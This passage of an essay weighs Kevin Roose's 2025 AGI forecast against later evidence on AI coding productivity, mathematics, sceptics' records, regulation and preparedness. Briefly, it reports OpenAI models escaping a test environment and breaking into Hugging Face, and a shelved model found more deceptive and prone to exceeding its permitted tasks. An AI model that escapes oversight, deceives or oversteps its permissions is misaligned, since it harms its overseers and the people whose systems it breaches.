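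METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the newcomers. Both estimates were also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. When people refuse to give up a tool even for money, that is some evidence that it helps them, although the first trial showed that they can be wrong.

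By 2026 the gains were easier to see. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got accepted. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each one's output before and after starting to use AI. To account for the general trend, they used colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group.

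A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept climbing with use. By the tenth month, the company's output had nearly doubled. The share of changes that it later reversed did not rise, and the changes got larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer's workload doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, and the researchers treat its results as an upper bound. Its gains came mostly in newer code and barely appeared in the oldest, which suggests that Friedman's startups were an unusually favorable sample.

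Writing more code does not necessarily produce more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Those who had adopted every generation of AI coding tool made 180% more commits (small sets of saved changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. The number of new apps rose in four large app marketplaces, but people did not use new apps any more than before.

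The economists attribute this to weak links. Someone still has to review the code, decide what to build and launch it, and writing code faster does little for those jobs. The economists estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at each stage, which means that one is a very poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula, with the two inputs weighted equally, even unlimited AI-written code would raise a stage's output by only about 26%.

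The most quoted figure, that Claude now writes 90% of its own code, should be read with caution, because a high share can come from AI adding extra code as well as from people writing less. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports the figure in its coverage of the documents Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing. Earlier in the year, The Decoder reported a share of more than 80% and an eightfold rise since 2024 in the code each engineer shipped per day, but noted that the real gain in productivity was unclear. If those two earlier numbers count the same code, the part Claude didn't write could still be up to 1.6 times everything an engineer shipped per day in 2024. One practitioner interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) called code volume a "canary in a coal mine", useful as a warning but unsuitable as a target.

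Later evidence on how people and AI divide the work largely supports Roose's engineers, who described their role as supervision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

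### Mathematics and mistakes since the column

AI has progressed further in mathematics than Roose's column suggested. The medal-level scores he mentioned date from July 2024, when specialised systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the six Olympiad problems and finished one point short of gold. A year later, general-purpose models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six, enough for gold. OpenAI followed with the Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026.

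Unlike Olympiad problems, which are hard but already solved, Navier–Stokes had never been solved, so a model could not have copied the answer from the internet. Marcus objected that the AI may only have been reproducing its training data when it made the fridge app, but that cannot explain a result like this. His point about verification still holds, because a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line.

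Progress on errors is harder to measure. In March 2025, Marcus cited a test in which more than a third of the outputs of GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's latest model, were hallucinations. Such figures depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so they don't reliably indicate how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use.

The programmer and essayist Dan Luu wrote in a 2026 post, *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, that chatbots had gone from nearly useless for checking facts to "halfway decent" in a year. ChatGPT caught real mistakes in the post, but it also objected to jokes. This is one writer's experience, and it fits Roose's claim that errors still happen but have become rarer.

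Developers have also learned to catch errors that the models still make. Luu noted in 2024 that an AI could write passable code if a program reran the AI until the code compiled and passed its tests. This method works even if the model is no more truthful than before, but it requires a test, and there isn't one for a report on the American constitution.

### Were the hardened sceptics wrong?

Roose did not name the hardened sceptics he called "wrong on the merits". The obvious candidate is Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster whom Luu calls the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen.

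In his post, Luu checks Zitron's predictions and finds a poor record. He had ChatGPT collect predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, read the posts they came from, and dropped any that could not be proven wrong. Zitron said Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job, but the app reached 750 million. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% the following year.

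Zitron said in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber" for over a year, though o1 was released during that time. He also argued in 2024 that hallucinations were as good as they would get and that this capped what AI could do. The test-and-retry loop alone was enough to refute that argument. In January 2026 he said models were basically the same as a year before. Luu reports that by the middle of 2026 he was admitting to limited improvement.

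The audit isn't a random sample, and Luu expects it to contain errors. He also left out Zitron's correct prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, because it was almost certain to come true. Counting it would not support the claim that the models had stopped improving, which is the claim Roose was attacking. The hardened sceptics were wrong about that in March 2025 and are more wrong now.

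Roose's charge applies less easily to Marcus. Even Casey Newton, Roose's podcast partner, conceded in a column against the sceptics that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". Marcus did underestimate how much models would improve. In February 2025 he wrote that AI companies were making only "mild improvements", a description that no longer fits models that solve open problems in mathematics. But he also warned that debugging and maintaining code are harder than writing it. A year later, the reviewers in He and colleagues' study had twice as many changes to check.

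## The argument for preparing early

Roose's third reason was meant to hold even if his forecast was wrong, and he admitted that he and many others "could be wrong about our timelines". He argued that most of the advice he had heard about preparing for AGI was worth following anyway. Starting too early would therefore do little harm, while starting too late could mean losing the chance to shape the technology "when it matters most".

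### If AGI comes in 2036

Roose said his advice would stay the same if AGI came in 2036 instead of 2026. In the Oman Observer text, he named three possible causes of such a delay: an energy shortage might stop companies from building bigger data centres, they might not get enough advanced chips, or today's model designs and training methods might be unable to reach AGI without further breakthroughs.

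Many researchers expected that last problem. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the same month as the column. Of those surveyed, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is evidence against any near-consensus outside the companies, but it weakens Roose's advice less, because the researchers were judging whether current methods would be enough, not how long it would take to find better ones.

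A ten-year delay would also leave less spare time than it seems. A child who started school at five in 2025 will be 16 in 2036, and planning and building a power line can easily take most of a decade. Other preparations, such as rules written for the chatbots of 2025, may not fit the systems of 2036, so there is a case for starting the slow, durable work first and leaving the rest until people know more.

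Roose cited social media as evidence that delay is dangerous, because people missed its risks until Facebook and Twitter were "too big and entrenched to change". By that standard it was already late for AI, since by the column's count 400 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Max Read told CJR that Facebook's success depended on whether users signed up, while AI's depends much more on bosses, politicians and investors who hope to cut labour costs. That difference makes the comparison less gloomy, since Read thought journalists still had a fair amount of influence over that small group.

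### The six measures

Roose passed on six pieces of advice for institutions:

- modernise energy infrastructure
- harden cybersecurity
- approve AI-designed drugs faster
- write rules to prevent the most serious AI harms
- teach AI literacy in schools
- put social and emotional development ahead of "soon-to-be-obsolete technical skills"

He called them all sensible "with or without AGI".

Cybersecurity fits that description best. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The centre said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. An organisation that took Roose's advice in March 2025 would have benefited from it in autumn 2026, whether or not it expected AGI.

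Improving the power grid has more opponents. By March 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, President Trump had a plan to build data centres faster while protecting communities from jumps in electricity prices. The plan also sought to override state AI laws, so it advanced one of Roose's measures at the expense of another. The backlash against data centres then became a key issue in the midterm elections, according to WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*. People who would welcome a better grid may still object to paying for one so that a data centre can open nearby.

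On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that it found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The trial itself will presumably take up most of that time, so regulators could make approval much faster only by asking for less evidence, and patients would bear the risk. If regulators can safely move faster, it is also unclear why they should do so only for AI-designed drugs.

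States have done more than Congress to regulate AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Three major federal proposals were still pending on 4 December 2026, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

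Roose knew that some technology leaders feared premature and heavy-handed regulation. He answered that the Trump administration wanted to speed up AI development. His answer gives a reason to think such regulation is unlikely, but it does not show that the regulation would be harmless.

The two largest US school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (September 2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and the Los Angeles moratorium covers all students. Teachers can still explain how a chatbot works, but AI literacy is hard to teach without practice.

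The advice to favour social and emotional development is the hardest to justify "with or without AGI". A technical skill is only "soon-to-be-obsolete" if AI keeps improving, so the advice depends on part of the forecast. There is some evidence for this part. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But if progress had stalled in 2025, pupils who gave up mathematics lessons for emotional development might have lost something useful.

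Roose said little about keeping AI systems under human control. Only the advice about serious harms could cover it, and he did not say so, although he had just described companies testing their models for scheming and deception. The omission looks worse now that OpenAI's models have escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Better security would help the victims of an escaped model but would not prevent the escape.

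The SAFE AI Act, one of the federal proposals, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Few people would want such limits if they thought AGI was a fantasy. Roose made his argument easier by choosing measures that hardly anyone objects to in principle, but the case for some of the measures that matter most for control depends on how likely and how near powerful AI is.

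### Preparing without short timelines

A month after the column, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come quickly. They also expected people to stay in control and to spend a growing share of their work supervising AI. Narayanan made this case to Roose and Casey Newton on the Hard Fork episode *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology? + HatGPT*. The hosts introduced it as the view that AI was "massively overhyped", which understates how much change the essay predicts.

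Narayanan and Kapoor still wanted a lot of preparation. They favoured resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harms it failed to predict. Their proposals included incident reporting and whistleblower protection, both of which are in California's law, and help for defenders who use AI against cyberattacks.

"AI as Normal Technology" disagrees with people who fear superintelligence about restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers. It argues that this would concentrate power and leave society with fewer defences. If that is right, overpreparing is sometimes the more dangerous mistake, because a measure that protects people from a superintelligence could make an ordinary technology riskier.

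The evidence since "AI as Normal Technology" came out is mixed for its argument. AI has advanced in mathematics far faster than the word "normal" suggests. But the gap Demirer and colleagues found between writing code and releasing software is the kind of delay the paper described.

People with very different AI timelines can agree that a plan is necessary. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) describes a conversation between researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Both think either number is high enough to require a serious plan.

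Kokotajlo and Erdil should still disagree about some precautions. A precaution is worth buying if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose a measure costs $30 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage, but only if the explosion comes before 2029. Kokotajlo should buy it because he expects it to save more than $50 billion, but Erdil should not, because he expects it to save about $20 billion. If it cost $10 billion, both should buy it. If it would pay for itself in other ways, neither needs a forecast. Roose claimed that most of the measures on his list would pay for themselves in this way. Better cybersecurity probably would, but a limit on how fast AI can improve would not.

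### Who gains from talk of AGI

Roose did not consider the harm that talk of imminent AGI could do. The AI Now Institute argues that this harm is large, and cites his column for the phrase "just around the corner", which it presents as the AI firms' argument. Roose had used the phrase to report what engineers and entrepreneurs told him every week.

According to the institute, the promise that AGI is always about to arrive keeps money flowing to the few companies with enough data and computing power to build it. It also gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI affects people's lives. Such a large promise can justify almost any expense. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's effect on the climate because people are not organised to solve climate change anyway. By that reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving it,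 so the data centres should go ahead.

The institute also gives a historical example of a government that prepared too early. In the 1980s the Reagan administration, worried that Japan would dominate AI, spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative meant to advance the field generally. The programme failed even by its own standards. Roose could reply that better grids and security would have been useful regardless, which this programme evidently was not. But a government that hears AGI is near may well spend on AI instead of on the sensible measures on his list.

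Read shared the worry about money and told CJR that journalists who say AGI is coming become "part of the industry". That is a real problem, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is true, since accurate reporting can also enrich the companies it covers.

The charge that AGI talk helps companies escape scrutiny looks weaker in December 2026 than it did in 2025. Three states have passed laws on advanced AI, and members of Congress want to let the government block dangerous models. Fear of powerful AI seems to have brought the companies more attention from lawmakers. The institute's complaint that such fears narrow the debate holds up better. One of its examples is nurses who want a say in how their hospital uses AI, and the state laws described above do nothing for them. The institute's claim that AGI talk hides the "shallowness" of current models does not hold up now that models have solved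 open problems in mathematics.

### Merchant and the Luddites

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early 19th century. His criticism overlaps with that of the institute, which takes much of its history of the term AGI from a report he wrote for it.

In *On AGI, mass automation, and what the Luddites really fought against*, published in Blood in the Machine, Merchant says a *Hard Fork* producer asked him for a short critique of the show. Roose and Newton planned to respond to people who found their AI coverage too bullish. Merchant had been urging them to have more critics on. Roose joked that he would do it only if he could give Merchant a cattle brand reading "FEEL THE AGI". Merchant agreed, on the condition that he could brand Roose with "THE LUDDITES WERE RIGHT".

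*Why You Should Be a Luddite* (Current Affairs, 2024) quotes Merchant as saying that Luddism is about "questioning who machinery serves". This is quite different from the scepticism Roose attacked in his column. Each improvement in the models weakens the sceptic's case that AI is an illusion but strengthens the Luddite's case, because a machine that works is a greater threat to someone's living than one that doesn't.

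Merchant's question exposes another gap in the six measures. Roose warned that people might not notice powerful AI until it was "eliminating their job", but nothing on his list would help a 45-year-old who had lost a job. The advice about schools is for the next generation. The measures also wouldn't give employees a say in what their employer automates. The AI Now Institute complains that stories about AGI treat workers as "collateral damage", even though workers know a good deal about how to make the change work.

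### Would the companies slow down?

Roose thought the leading companies were unlikely to "pump the brakes voluntarily" because hundreds of billions of dollars were going into the next generation of models. OpenAI provided a partial counterexample in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

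OpenAI applied its own standards and gave up a product launch, so Roose was too pessimistic about releases. But this was an easy case, because customers don't want a deceptive model that goes beyond its instructions either. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

A company can hold back a release without slowing development. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than the ones they sold. Roose's remark was about the money going into new models, and he has been right about that so far.

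### What Roose says now

Roose published *The AGI Chronicles* on 6 October 2026, a month after Greg Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Roose says on his website that the book draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its subtitle describes a race to create "an Artificial Superintelligence", a goal beyond AGI.

Roose's advice seems unchanged. The website describes one of his articles, apparently the 2025 column, as "Why I think we should take the possibility of transformative AI seriously." This is the column's most modest conclusion, and it includes neither a date nor the term AGI. He has not withdrawn his old forecast on the site, and he had little reason to after Brockman's statement.

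Roose sounds harsher in CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026) than he did in the column. Its headline quotation, "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths," could describe either the models or the people who build them. Either reading is a change from the column, where he treated the executives as witnesses worth hearing and the models mostly as tools whose power people underestimated.

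The book also supports the objection that the insiders' beliefs are older than the models cited as evidence for them. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) says the book reminds readers that the billionaires behind AI have been fighting over the danger of rogue systems for a decade or more.

Roose still appears neutral about the outcome. The book's blurb, which Porchlight Book Company carries, describes an intelligence that "could either save humanity or destroy it". This language is more dramatic than the column's but also leaves both outcomes open.
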